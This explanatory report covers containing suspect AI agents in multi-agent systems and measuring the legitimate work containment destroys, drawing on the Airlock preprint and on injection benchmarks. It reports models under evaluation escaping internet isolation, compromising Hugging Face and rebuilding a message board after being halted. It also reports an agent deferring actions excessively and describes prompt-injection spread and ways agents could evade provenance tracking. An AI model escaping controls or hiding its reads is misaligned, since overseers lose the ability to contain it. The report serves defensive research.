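# Containing the outputs of a suspected AI agent and measuring the legitimate work lost

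## What has to be decided when an agent is suspected

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses steps toward a goal and carries them out with tools that let it search, read files, write to databases or place orders. A multi-agent system splits one job among several agents. For example, one may collect prices while another writes to suppliers and a third pays them. The agents act on each other's results, often within seconds and with no person in between, so when one of them turns out to be faulty, others may already have read what it wrote.

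Containment is the operator's response when an agent is suspected. The operator, whether a person or control software, stops or holds part of the system until someone understands the fault, and must decide how much to stop. Stopping too little may let a payment go out based on a wrong figure, while stopping too much destroys work unrelated to the fault. Here, a suspect agent is one that an alert identifies as faulty, compromised or misbehaving, whether or not the alert is right. The containment scope is the set of agents, data, permissions and pending actions that the operator stops or holds.

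### How agents pass work to one another

*Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes two ways for agents to exchange results. They can do it directly, by sending each other messages in a fixed format, or indirectly, by leaving information in a shared memory, sometimes a "blackboard" divided by topic or task, and checking it later for updates. In *RepLLM* (2025), a system for reproducing published research on computer networks, the shared memory is simply a folder that every agent can open, in the same workspace as the code and intermediate outputs that later stages read and change. Unlike a message, a file in a shared folder has no addressee, so without a log nobody can tell afterwards which agents opened it.

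An agent can also hand over a whole task to another agent. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, standardises this step. As *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes it, one agent sends a message, gets back a task with an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed", and finally receives an artifact, the protocol's term for whatever the task produced. The protocol treats the receiving agent as opaque, so the caller can't see its tools, memory or plan. This complicates containment, because an operator who wants to know whether a supplier's agent has already used a wrong figure can look up the state of the task, but not what that agent has read.

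*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on a containment system of the same name, distinguishes three kinds of link through which one agent can influence another. A data link connects an agent that reads a file or message to whoever produced it. A session link connects successive turns of a conversation, because what an assistant read in the first turn may still be in its memory at the tenth. An authority link connects a delegated task to the task that started it. In this system, contamination spreads along data and session links but not along authority links, though a wrong figure in the instructions for a delegated task would spread as data.

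Data is tainted if the suspect source produced it, or if it came from anything that had earlier read data that was already tainted. Reading version one of a file does not taint an agent's output if the fault entered with version two. Identifying tainted data therefore requires a provenance record, a log of which agent or task read which output, and when. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such logs, includes messages, retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory items and delegation steps among the things to log. It also points out that a false memory item can cause an action without supporting anything. The sources an agent cites for a decision therefore can't replace a record of what it read.

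### Why permissions do not stop a bad output

Operators already limit what each agent may do. In the runtime that Zhan and colleagues built, a new task c receives only permissions that the administrator's policy grants to its agent and that the delegating task p also holds: Scope(c) ⊆ Grant(agent(c)) ∩ Scope(p). Each permission pairs a kind of action with a target, such as a command to a particular lamp. Such a rule doesn't cover the data behind the action, so an agent with permission to order paper can order it at a wrong price and still pass every permission check.

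*SafeFlow* (2026) describes a case with three agents. Agent A reads a configuration file for remote logins, which may be reasonable. It sends an extract to Agent B, which sends Agent C a rewritten version that still contains the login token. Agent C then prepares an email to an outside address. No intermediate step needs to be blocked on its own. The applicable rule forbids the whole path from a secret to an outside recipient, and a check that examines one agent at a time cannot detect that path.

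Ordinary mistakes spread the same way, because agents tend to adopt what they read. In one test, Zhan and colleagues corrupted a booking in a shared calendar that language-model agents used to prepare three meeting rooms and a lobby. Across six model deployments, the model that read the wrong entry adopted it in every run with a fault, including 80 runs with Qwen 3.8 27B. In the Qwen runs where the top-level planner read the entry, at least six agents below it based their computations on the corrupted plan.

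Shared storage makes errors spread faster. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, explains that each agent trusts the common store, so corrupt content can spread faster than checks on individual agents can contain it. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), on agents for mathematical research, reports that in a fully open workspace other agents often reuse and amplify one agent's misstep. Its remedy is to give each agent a private folder to write in. This keeps agents from overwriting each other's files, but later agents still read the earlier results and can pick up errors from them. According to *Exploring Robust Multi-Agent Workflows for Environmental Data Management* (2026), long pipelines with irreversible steps fail mainly because errors pass from one step to the next, rather than because of any single bad output.

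Containment is meant to prevent leaks. A leak is a protected action that depends on tainted data and takes effect after the alert. A protected action is one with outside effects, such as a payment or a device command, that must never depend on tainted data. The operator decides which actions are protected. Zhan and colleagues ran a smart-home service in which commands to devices were protected but text replies to users were not.

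### What brings an agent under suspicion

Injected instructions are the best-known cause. An agent reads a web page, email or tool output containing text addressed to it, and follows that text as if its user had written it. The instruction can also be stored in the agent's memory and take effect later. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, has separate entries for poisoned memory, unprotected messages between agents, and failures that cascade from one agent to the next.

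Data can go stale without an attacker. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists the continued spread of outdated facts and unresolved contradictions among the characteristic failures of memory shared by many agents. Zhan and colleagues saw a case of outdated data with three commercial coding agents, two of which reviewed a document while the third revised it. Three times, a lagging copy of the document store gave a reviewer an old version. The reviewer may have done its job perfectly well with the outdated text.

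Malfunctions are more mundane and probably common, though nobody seems to have measured how often they set off an alert. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts them into types, including agents that lose information they had already established, settings that do not reach the next component intact, and messages that do not reach their intended recipient.

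Misbehaviour means that the agent itself does things its operator did not authorise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zhan and colleagues recount that the agents had used legitimately held credentials for a package repository to set up a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. Zhan and colleagues designed their system for faults and for agents that do not adapt to evade it, so their test results do not apply to an agent that works around a hold.

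When the alert arrives, the operator may not know which of these causes is behind it. The alert may have been triggered by a content check or by a broken rule, such as a task exceeding its time limit or calling for an action outside its scope. It may also point to a symptom several steps downstream, which the operator first has to trace back to its origin. The cause still affects the scope of containment, because a stale file produces nothing new, while an agent under injected instructions can keep producing bad output for as long as it runs.

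### Early and late alerts

An alert is early if no other agent has yet read the bad output, and late if at least one has. After an early alert, the operator can, in principle, contain the error by withholding one file. After a late alert, the error is also in the memory of the agents that read the output and in whatever they have written since.

In the smart-home service, a planner supplies a device schedule at the start, and an assistant then handles users' questions and requests, some of which lead it to switch a desk lamp. Zhan and colleagues put a wrong entry into the schedule and raised the alert 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users. By then, in the median run without containment, 15 of 81 tasks were tainted and seven wrong lamp commands had gone out. Thirteen more wrong commands could still be prevented, the first of them due 7.6 seconds later. In seven other workflows,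 a median of five tasks were already tainted when the late alert was raised, about half the number the fault would eventually reach.

When the alert came, agents had issued only one of the 76 preventable actions. The rest would come from work that had not started, so an operator who cancelled everything in the queue would have stopped almost none of the 76.

The response to an early alert can also arrive too late. In the same experiments, the 99th-percentile delay for a control command to the busiest site reached 2.3 seconds, long enough for another agent to open the file. All these timings come from one preprint. The researchers chose when each alert occurred in these comparisons and made every alert name the true origin, so the figures measure how far a fault spreads in a given time, not how soon a real detector would notice it.

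### What an operator can stop

The most obvious target is a running task, which the operator can pause or cancel. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in widely used agent frameworks, cancelling does not always stop an action already under way. According to the A2A reference, Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, the caller of a cancel request should expect no more updates about the task, if the agent supports cancelling at all, but the work behind the task may not have ended.

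The system can leave a stored output, such as a file or a memory entry, in place and refuse to give it to new readers. This doesn't affect agents that have already read it. The system can also hold a message in its queue, or hold a scheduled action, such as a payment, past its due time, if it places the hold before the message is delivered or the action runs.

Withdrawing an agent's permissions or revoking its credentials leaves the agent running. Withdrawing a permission blocks one kind of action, so an assistant that may no longer command devices can still answer questions. A credential is the key or token with which an agent identifies itself to a service. Revoking it ends every action that depends on it, including legitimate actions by other agents that share the same key. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that after the July incident OpenAI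 asked for its credentials to be revoked and learned that they were already void.

In the system of Zhan and colleagues, the operator can lift a hold on a task, on its outgoing traffic, or on a queued message or scheduled action, but cannot undo a revocation. Lifting a hold after someone has judged the data or the task safe is called a release. Controls for stopping things are fairly widespread, but ways to identify what to stop are less common. Zhan and colleagues compared seven agent frameworks and protocols, using official documentation and released software, and found none with a control that finds the readers of a bad output.

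### A purchasing example

In an invented case, a research agent in a company's purchasing system has written a price table with one wrong entry and has no work left. An alert now flags the agent, but too late to stop the table from being used. The agents handling a purchase order and an internal memo have read the table, and a customer support session has read the memo. Five tasks remain, totaling 80 units of work, where a unit is a fixed amount of computing.

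| Remaining task | Units | Has read | Protected action | Affected units | Healthy units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | 10 | the price table | yes | 10 | 0 |
| Internal memo | 5 | the price table | no | 5 | 0 |
| Support session | 20 | the memo | no | 4 | 16 |
| Payroll | 30 | neither | yes | 0 | 30 |
| Invoice filing | 15 | neither | no | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | | | 19 | 61 |

Invoice filing belongs to the same team as the research agent, though it has used nothing the agent wrote.

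Healthy work, here 61 units, is work that the bad output did not affect, and it can include tainted work. The support session has read the memo, so by the definition all 20 of its units are tainted. Together with the purchase order and the memo, that makes 35 tainted units. Only 19 of these are affected, because most of the session has nothing to do with prices. A provenance record shows who read what but not what difference the reading made, so an operator does not have the information in the last two columns of the table when the alert arrives. The coding agents of Zhan and colleagues had the same problem. After three writes based on stale text, their system marked 11 of 22 entries on the agents' shared board as tainted because of exposure alone.

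Healthy work that containment stops, delays or forces agents to repeat is collateral loss. The operator has to weigh it against the cost of a leak, and has five possible responses:

- Stop only the suspect agent, by cancelling its tasks and blocking its output, and leave all other agents running.
- Stop the whole system, or block every action with outside effects, whatever data it rests on.
- Impose a full quarantine, which pauses every tainted task and holds everything it has produced.
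- Make a selective cut, the cheapest set of holds and revoked permissions that separates tainted work from protected actions, and let the affected agents work on behind it.
- Return the system to a state from before the bad output, repeat the work that depended on it, and release what proves safe.

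## Measuring the legitimate work that containment destroys

Every containment response stops some wrong actions and some legitimate work, so the two need separate measures. An operator who counts only the wrong payments that got through will always prefer to stop the whole system, while one who counts only finished tasks will prefer to stop nothing.

The share of healthy work that survives containment can be misleading on its own, as a stress test of Airlock shows. Zhan and colleagues ran a workflow with 63 agents 22 times and set off an alert in each run. On average, between 89% and 98% of the healthy work survived, depending on how many sites the agents were spread over, but 21 of the 22 runs leaked. The central log had fallen so far behind that wrong actions took effect before the controller detected them. This delay also explains why so much healthy work survived, since containment came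 too late to stop much work of any kind.

### What each measure counts and misses

Leaks after the alert measure the harm that a response failed to prevent. Zhan and colleagues call a run clean if it ends without a leak. This definition ignores wrong actions from before the alert, which no response could have prevented, and wrong output that the operator chose not to protect, such as a false answer to a customer. A run with one leak fails the same test as a run with twenty, so the share of clean runs should be reported with the number of leaks.

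Airlock took a median of 0.18 seconds in the main tests to confirm that its holds were in place, and the mathematical guarantee for its selective cut covers only what happens after that confirmation. When scoring, Zhan and colleagues started the count at the alert itself, which is stricter.

Completed work is the share of the healthy work at risk that finishes by the end of the run, with each task weighted by the computing it needs. Kept work is the same share, excluding tasks that ran a second time. The two can differ widely when a response rewinds the system. In one comparison, a rollback completed a median of 100% of the healthy work but kept only 16%. Redone work should be counted separately because a repeated task may also repeat an outside action, such as a payment.

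None of these shares accounts for time. If an operator pauses a task and lets it continue two hours later, the task may count as kept or lost, depending on when the counting stops. Added delay therefore needs a separate measure, and measuring it for each step or for the whole job can lead to different conclusions. The provenance record adds delay even when nothing is wrong. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, handing a task from one agent to another took 165 to 836 milliseconds with the record switched on, against 7 to 50 milliseconds with A2A. One kind of hand-off took 12.2 times as long as with A2A, exceeding the researchers' own limit of three times. Whole workflows still finished within 8.5% of A2A's time because the agents spent most of it computing.

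For agents that answer people, the number of answers shows whether the service is still running, and the number of correct answers shows whether it is worth using. An assistant that keeps replying from a corrupted memory gives many answers but few correct ones.

Finally, when an alert is false, all the work is legitimate, and everything the response stops is collateral loss. An operator whose detector often raises false alerts will have this kind of loss more often than any other, but a test in which every alert is true can't measure it.

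### The measures applied to the purchasing example

In the purchasing example, 61 of the 80 remaining units are healthy. The last column shows the case where the price table was right all along, so all 80 are healthy. In every column, the operator lifts no hold before the count ends.

| Response | Wrong order goes out | Healthy units kept, of 61 | Kept work | Other affected units let out | Units stopped if the alert is false, of 80 |
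|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the suspect agent | yes | 61 | 100% | 9 | 0 |
| Stop its whole team | yes | 46 | 75% | 9 | 15 |
| Stop everything | no | 0 | 0% | 0 | 80 |
| Block all protected actions | no | 31 | 51% | 9 | 40 |
| Full quarantine | no | 45 | 74% | 0 | 35 |
| Selective cut | no | 61 | 100% | 9 | 10 |

Stopping the suspect agent preserves all the legitimate work but doesn't prevent the leak, because the research agent had already finished and the purchasing agent already had the price. Stopping its whole team also halts invoice filing, which loses 15 units of legitimate work without preventing anything more. Blocking all protected actions stops the order, but it also stops payroll, which never used the price table.

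Full quarantine and the selective cut both hold the order. They differ over the support session, where quarantine loses 16 healthy units to stop four affected ones. The cut lets the session and the memo continue, so nine affected units get out, in a memo with a wrong price and some wrong answers to a customer. Judged only by the work kept, the cut does much better. Whether it is the better choice overall depends on how much harm the memo and the answers do, and the operator made that judgment in advance by leaving them unprotected.

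The score also depends on the unit of counting. The table divides the support session into healthy and affected parts, whereas Zhan and colleagues count whole tasks. Counting whole tasks here, and classing the session as affected because part of it was, would leave only 45 healthy units. Full quarantine keeps all 45, so its score would rise from 74% to 100% even though it kept the same work.

### Why a measurement needs a second run

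The example is easy to score because its author knows which units the wrong price affected and that everything else would have gone well. In a real system, agents also fail for reasons unrelated to containment. If a support session ends without an answer during a quarantine, the quarantine may have stopped it, or the model may have failed at the task.

The remedy is a paired run, which repeats the same plan without containment. If the fault is present in both runs, the uncontained run shows which wrong actions were still to come and could have been prevented. A third run, without the fault, shows how much work the system finishes when it is working properly. The runs must otherwise be identical, which is hard to arrange with language models because they may choose different steps each time they get the same job.

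To tell which work was healthy, the tester needs ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what the fault changed, which a paired run doesn't provide. Testers usually get it by planting the fault themselves. Someone who has altered one booking in a calendar knows the right booking and can check every later action against it. A provenance record shows only who read the calendar, so it can't replace this knowledge.

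### How the Airlock experiments work

Zhan and colleagues solved the problem of pairing by replacing the language-model agents in most of their tests with deterministic workers, which are scripted programs that carry out a fixed plan step by step. The same plan produces the same messages and actions under every response, so any difference in the outcome comes from the response. However, a scripted worker never detects that a figure looks odd or pauses to ask a question.

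The test system had three sites, each with its own control program, and connections to real smart-home devices. It ran these workloads:

| Workload | Agents | Tasks | Planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home service | 3 | 81 | a wrong entry in the device schedule, which stays in the assistant's memory |
| Cross-team workflow | 7 | 17 | a wrong value that passes to another team and reaches a device |
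| Long conversation | 7 | 16 | an outdated setting that later turns still carry after the source is corrected |
| Single reader | 7 | 9 | one bad output, read by one agent that commands a device |
| Top-level plan | 7 | 14 | a corrupted plan that reaches every agent below |
| Three random workflows | 7 | 27 to 34 | a fault in a computer-generated plan |

In a variant of the cross-team workflow, tainted tasks also spread contamination actively, by taking undeclared actions and starting up to 200 new tasks. The researchers set the rate at which this happens to 0.3 or 1.0.

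In the workflows, the early alert came a median of 0.93 seconds after the bad output, and the late alert came after the other agents had begun to read it. The researchers ran each combination of workload, alert time and response three times, or five times in the smart-home service, which gave 54 runs with a fault for each response in the main comparison. They also ran the same plans on A2A and on LangGraph, a widely used framework that arranges agents' steps as a graph, using each one's own stop and rollback controls. In total they report 1,832 runs on the test system.

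Another 161 runs used language models in the test where agents prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar. The agents set real lamps and posted announcements, both protected actions. An assistant answered six questions about the day's schedule, while a scripted lobby agent followed its own timetable and never read the calendar. The corrupted booking reached either the top-level planner or a single room agent, and the alert followed 20 seconds later. Of these runs, 86 used Qwen 3.8 27B on local machines. The rest used Gemma 4 31B, the commercial models GPT 6.1 sol, Gemini 4 and Opus 5.5, or a mixed setup where Opus planned for Qwen agents.

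The researchers scored all runs from records kept at the destination, where each action arrives, rather than from Airlock's own log. A command that slipped past Airlock would also be missing from its log. In the meeting-room runs, they also checked the home-automation software's history of each lamp. All 1,870 changes in lamp state matched a command that Airlock had let through, and none of the 704 lamp commands it had held reached a lamp.

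The researchers did a further 24,266 runs in a simulator that uses the same control code. The simulator keeps all events in a single, perfectly ordered log, so it cannot reproduce the lag that overwhelmed the 63-agent test. Based on the simulator, the researchers predicted that every run with 32 sites would be clean, but none of the ten runs on real machines was. The simulator's results are therefore more useful for comparing responses than for predicting how well a large system would perform.

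Before each set of tests, the researchers recorded their predictions and the thresholds for judging them in an internal log rather than a public registry, so outsiders cannot verify the dates. The preprint reports failures as well as successes. The hand-offs exceeded the overhead limit, and the researchers wrongly predicted that the selective cut would need fewer control operations than a simpler method. The preprint also lists five procedural changes the researchers made while setting up the test system.

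### What the Airlock experiments leave open

Zhan and colleagues built Airlock, chose the workloads and wrote the adapters that ran the competing controls. That is normal for a first publication on a system, but a different team might have chosen workloads that suit Airlock less well or configured the competing controls better. The runtime's code is public, so another team could repeat the comparison with its own workloads and configurations.

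Every alert in the main comparisons named the true source of the fault. Zhan and colleagues added 36 runs in which the alert pointed only to a downstream symptom and the controller had to guess the origin. The controller always ranked the symptom first and the true origin second, and it acted on its first guess. Twenty-seven runs were clean, but all nine runs with a corrupted top-level plan leaked because other branches fed by the same plan kept running. The perfect or near-perfect rates of clean runs in the main comparisons therefore depend partly on alerts that name the true source, which no detector can guarantee. Those alerts were also always true, so the comparisons don't measure the loss after a false one.

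The agents also didn't try to evade the controls. The response and the estimate of the legitimate work it destroys both depend on the provenance record, which an agent would corrupt if it hid what it had read or passed information through a channel that Airlock doesn't monitor.

Lost work was measured over modest numbers of runs, so differences of a few percentage points between responses are unreliable. One comparison of the work kept under two responses used 48 matched runs and had an uncertainty of about six points either way. Gaps of fifty points or more are clearly real for these workloads.

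### Correct answers and answers given

The method of counting tainted answers mattered more than most of the engineering. For the smart-home service, Zhan and colleagues first predicted that at least 90% of users' requests would get an answer under the selective cut. While setting up the tests, they decided to count only correct answers.

The effect is easiest to see after a late alert, when the wrong schedule was already in the assistant's memory. The selective cut withdrew the assistant's permission to switch the lamp but let it keep talking, and it gave an average of 32.6 tainted answers per run. Under full quarantine, it gave no answers. The selective cut therefore scores higher if all answers count, but none of the containment methods tested produced a correct answer in any of the 55 runs with a late alert.

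The simulation varied the value that the selective cut assigned to a tainted reply. With an early alert and a value of zero, the cut withheld the bad schedule before the assistant could read it. The assistant then answered every request in all 120 paired runs, with no wrong replies. When a tainted reply counted as kept work, letting the assistant read the schedule lost no work by that measure, and the simulation produced 13,556 wrong replies. A count of answers given would have shown almost no difference, since the assistant keeps replying either way.

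The stricter measure has its own weakness. It counts an answer from the smart-home service as correct only if no tainted data has touched it, so a good answer to a question unrelated to the wrong entry may have been scored as a failure. In the meeting-room tests, the researchers judged answers by their content instead. The assistant had also taken in the corrupted plan there, yet it answered five of six questions correctly and got only the one about the altered room wrong. The zero in the smart-home tests is probably too pessimistic for a service that mostly handles questions unrelated to the fault.

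Averages can obscure results as much as definitions can. After an early alert in the smart-home service, full quarantine averaged nine correct answers out of 45 across five runs. In one run, the hold arrived before the assistant's first read and all 45 answers were correct, while in the other four it came too late and none were.

### Task success in tests of single agents

Tests of single agents against injected instructions provide better evidence on the cost of false alarms. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, set the pattern with 97 user tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and 629 attack cases, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. They defined three measures:

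- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

A fixed program checks the outcome, for instance by looking at the bank account afterwards. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injected instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, solved 69% of tasks without an attack. Under attack, it solved 50% and carried out the attacker's goal in 48% of cases.

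One defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tested works much like a very blunt containment system. A detector scanned everything the agent's tools returned and aborted the agent as soon as it found something suspicious. The share of attack cases in which the agent solved the user's task fell from 50% to 21%. The researchers attribute the loss to the detector's many false positives. Correct alarms must also have contributed in these cases, because aborting the agent ends the user's task along with the attacker's.

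Researchers still use these measures in 2026, on newer versions of the suite. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, counts 949 attack cases in version 1.2.1. *StepGuard* (2026) uses attack success and task utility to judge a guard that inspects each tool call before it runs, and *Heads of Security* (2026) reports utility with and without an attack. The definitions have changed slightly. In *SecOPD*, the user's task and the attack can both succeed in the same run. An agent that pays the right bill and then sends money to the attacker therefore scores on both, whereas the 2024 definition would have given it no credit for the user's task.

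Utility without an attack, the share of ordinary tasks an agent solves when it is not under attack, is the closest thing to a measure of loss after a false alert. *AutoDojo* (2026), a generator of new attacks for such tests, reports that the standard attack on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases even without a defence. A filter called PIGuard reduced that to zero, but utility without an attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, which means the agent lost about two in five of the tasks it could otherwise do.

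Older tests probably understate such losses. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. A defence that holds an agent to its first plan therefore loses almost no utility on AgentDojo, though it would severely limit an agent whose work depends on what it reads in web pages or emails. AgentDojo also contains few harmless instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in before paying, so a filter that discards all of them is not penalised. *AgentDyn*'s 60 tasks all require replanning and include at least one helpful instruction, and they are combined with attacks to make 560 cases. Filters including PIGuard drove utility on these cases close to zero.

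Low attack rates can also come from agents that do less. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 never fell for an attack under the default prompt, but in the logs it often put off financial actions when the user had left details open. The researchers had to tell it that it had enough information to act before they could test the defence properly. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), renaming tools appeared to change success at ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, though the paper calls this effect suggestive rather than established. Both findings support comparing a defended run only with an undefended run that is otherwise identical.

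These tests have no downstream readers and no late alerts. They also score a task as solved or unsolved, so an agent interrupted at the last step scores no better than one that never started. Their figures measure the work lost when a mistaken alarm stops an agent, but an operator who also holds the work of five downstream agents would lose more.

### The cost of making agents more cautious

An operator can also try to make agents less likely to pass on malicious instructions. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) studied how much legitimate work is lost as a result in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated agents working toward shared objectives and let an attacker take over one of them to steer the rest. Malicious instructions then spread from agent to agent over several steps.

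The researchers tried two kinds of defence, each in two versions. One is a general safety instruction. The other, which they call vaccination, gives the agent a false memory of safely handling a malicious message. The defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions and the number that agents carried out, but tended to make the agents worse at collaborating. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) has since used "multi-agent security tax" as a general term for this trade-off between tighter control and performance.

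Unlike collateral loss, this loss occurs every day, because cautious agents collaborate less well whether or not anyone comes under suspicion. Until there is an alert, containment takes only the time needed to keep the provenance record. The two losses are also hard to add together, because a drop in the ability to collaborate does not translate directly into units of work lost. To compare them, an operator would have to run the same jobs under each kind of protection and measure the finished work, which Peigné and colleagues did not set out to do.

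### Measuring losses in live systems

All these figures come from test systems and simulations. Neither Zhan and colleagues nor the benchmark papers report how much work a company lost when it blocked agents in daily use. The nearest case is the document revision with three commercial coding agents, carried out while Airlock ran in observe mode. It gave an overhead of 3.2% to 9.1% of the reviewing agents' running time but no figure for lost work.

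A company can rarely measure the legitimate work lost to containment properly in a live system, because it can't run the same working day twice and seldom learns exactly what a fault affected. It could still record every hold, how long it lasted, and whether someone later judged the held item safe. The number of items judged safe would give a minimum for the legitimate work that containment delayed, since it would leave out any work that never started because its input was on hold.

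## Stopping only the suspect agent

The narrowest response to an alert is to stop the suspect agent, or block its output, and leave everything else running. This needs no provenance record, because the operator acts only on the agent named in the alert. It also takes little coordination. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, cutting the suspect agent's outgoing links took a median of two control messages, compared with 12 for full quarantine and 26.5 for the selective cut.

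If the alert is false, the operator loses only the suspect's remaining work and any work that depended on it. The size of the loss depends on the agent's role. Pausing one of three agents researching prices loses little work, but pausing the planner that assigns tasks to all the others can leave the whole system idle.

Stopping the source can be the best response to an early alert. If the alert in the purchasing example had come before anyone opened the price table, withholding that one file would have prevented the wrong order, the wrong memo and the wrong answers to the customer, while payroll and invoice filing carried on. In the smart-home service, Zhan and colleagues rejected the planner's corrupted schedule at the early alert, which blocked it before the assistant's first read in all five runs. No wrong lamp command went out, and all 45 answers were correct. Full quarantine and the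 selective cut each blocked that first read in only one of five runs.

### Four ways to cut off one agent

The simplest way to stop only the suspect agent is to cancel its tasks. A2A has no command that cancels them all at once, so the operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them one by one.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves a suspect agent running but stops its messages from reaching other agents. It is designed for agents that discuss a question over several rounds. After each round, the system builds a graph of the agents and the messages they have exchanged. A neural network trained on labelled attacks uses this graph to estimate how likely each agent is to be compromised. The system then deletes all outgoing links from the flagged agents for the next round, though they can still read messages.

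In one test of G-Safeguard, agents running GPT-4o-mini in a chain answered commonsense questions while some of them fed misinformation to the others. Without a defence, the attack success rate rose from 29% to 46% after three rounds. With G-Safeguard, it ended at 27.5%, so cutting links between agents stopped the misinformation from spreading but removed little of what was already there.

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) removes the agent with the highest anomaly score, along with its links, from later rounds. To compute the scores, it trains a network to compress the agents' replies and links and then reconstruct them. An agent gets a high score when the network reconstructs its reply badly, because such a reply does not fit the pattern of the conversation. The method needs no labelled attacks, but a correct reply that differs from all the others could also score as an anomaly.

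A finer method is to filter single claims. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe a filter that intercepts each message before delivery and works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with those the system has already confirmed. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass.
3. If any claim contradicts a confirmed one, the filter blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.
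4. For claims that are neither confirmed nor contradicted, the operator chooses a policy. The filter can forward them with a warning, check only those from influential agents, or check them all against outside evidence.

The filter drops the contradicted claims after a fixed number of failed rewrites so that the conversation does not stall. It constantly screens every agent's messages, so it is broader than a response to one suspect.

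### How these responses performed

Zhan and colleagues tested two controls on A2A and three on their own runtime, with alerts that always named the true source.

| Response | System | Runs without a leak | Kept work (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the suspect agent | A2A | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Block its output | A2A | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| Cut its outgoing links, after G-Safeguard | Airlock's runtime | 12 of 54 | 100% |
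| Reject its output, after *From Spark to Fire* | Airlock's runtime | 3 of 54 | 100% |
| Stop its whole team, after GUARDIAN | Airlock's runtime | 15 of 54 | 99% |

Responses that stopped only the suspect agent preserved nearly all the healthy work but leaked in most of the 54 runs. In 12 of those runs, tainted tasks actively spread the contamination. In ten separate runs of that kind on A2A, both controls leaked every time.

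The last three rows measure simplified stand-ins for published systems, and no other research group has repeated the comparison. The real G-Safeguard checks again after every round and can flag agents that became infected later, while its stand-in cut off only the original source. GUARDIAN removes one agent rather than its whole team, and the filter of Xie and colleagues screens every agent. The table shows the effect of acting on only the source or its team, but it is weak evidence of how the three full systems would have performed.

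In the smart-home service, rejecting the schedule at the late alert let 13 wrong lamp commands through, as many as with no containment. Cutting the planner's outgoing links let 11 through. Cutting the links also did badly at the early alert, when 17 of 20 wrong commands still went out and all 45 answers were tainted, probably because the planner had already written the schedule and others could still open it. An operator who relies on an early alert therefore has to block the existing output as well as the agent.

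Stopping the planner's whole team prevented every wrong lamp command at both alert times, but only because the team included the assistant. Shutting down the assistant also left every user without an answer.

### Where the remaining wrong actions come from

Cancelling the planner at the late alert in the smart-home service would not prevent further wrong commands. By then, the planner had finished its part and the wrong entry was in the assistant's memory. The assistant could issue a new wrong command, within its permissions, whenever a user's request involved the lamp.

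This is also why agents had issued only one of the 76 preventable actions when the alert came. The other 75 would come from later tasks, mostly those of agents the alert did not name. In the A2A runs, Zhan and colleagues found that every leaked action came from a downstream agent that had read the bad data before the alert. The operator still had time to stop most of these actions, but had to find the agents that had read the data or block the actions directly.

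Stopping the source is still worthwhile after a late alert if the source is still producing, as an agent under injected instructions may be.

How soon it becomes too late to stop only the suspect agent depends on which agents read its output. In a study independent of Airlock, Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in systems where one coordinating agent exchanges messages with several workers. When they planted it in the coordinator, the infection rate was 100% in both LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building multi-agent systems. When they planted it in a worker, the rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because a worker's error spread further only if the coordinator adopted it. Stopping a faulty worker can therefore be enough until the coordinator has used its result.

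### When a stop command leaves work running

Cancelling an agent can also fail to stop a tool the agent has already started. Khan tested this with small programs that contained no language model, so that any failure had to come from the framework. Each program started a tool, cancelled the run, and logged whether the tool's action still took effect. In all five Python frameworks tested, a tool running in a separate thread completed its action after the caller had received confirmation of the cancellation.

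Whether cancellation worked depended on details that an operator would rarely see. In three of those frameworks, it worked when the tool used Python's own method for interruptible tasks. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even a tool written that way finished its action, because the language has no way to interrupt such a task from outside. Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. A job that regularly reported back to the server received the cancellation and stopped, while an otherwise identical job that never reported back ran to the end.

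Time limits had similar gaps. In LangGraph and the Microsoft Agent Framework, an action could take effect after the framework had reported a timeout to the caller. CrewAI reported the timeout only once the work was complete. The OpenAI Agents SDK did not allow a time limit on a tool it could not interrupt, so the developer at least learns of the problem in advance.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that when a user interrupted a 30-second command in one mode, the harness (the program that runs a single agent's model and tools) immediately reported the command as aborted. But the command kept running and finished its side effect in all three trials.

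The seven frameworks and protocols that Zhan and colleagues compared provide few guarantees about work already under way. They include the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Framework or protocol | What the operator can stop | Work already under way |
|---|---|---|
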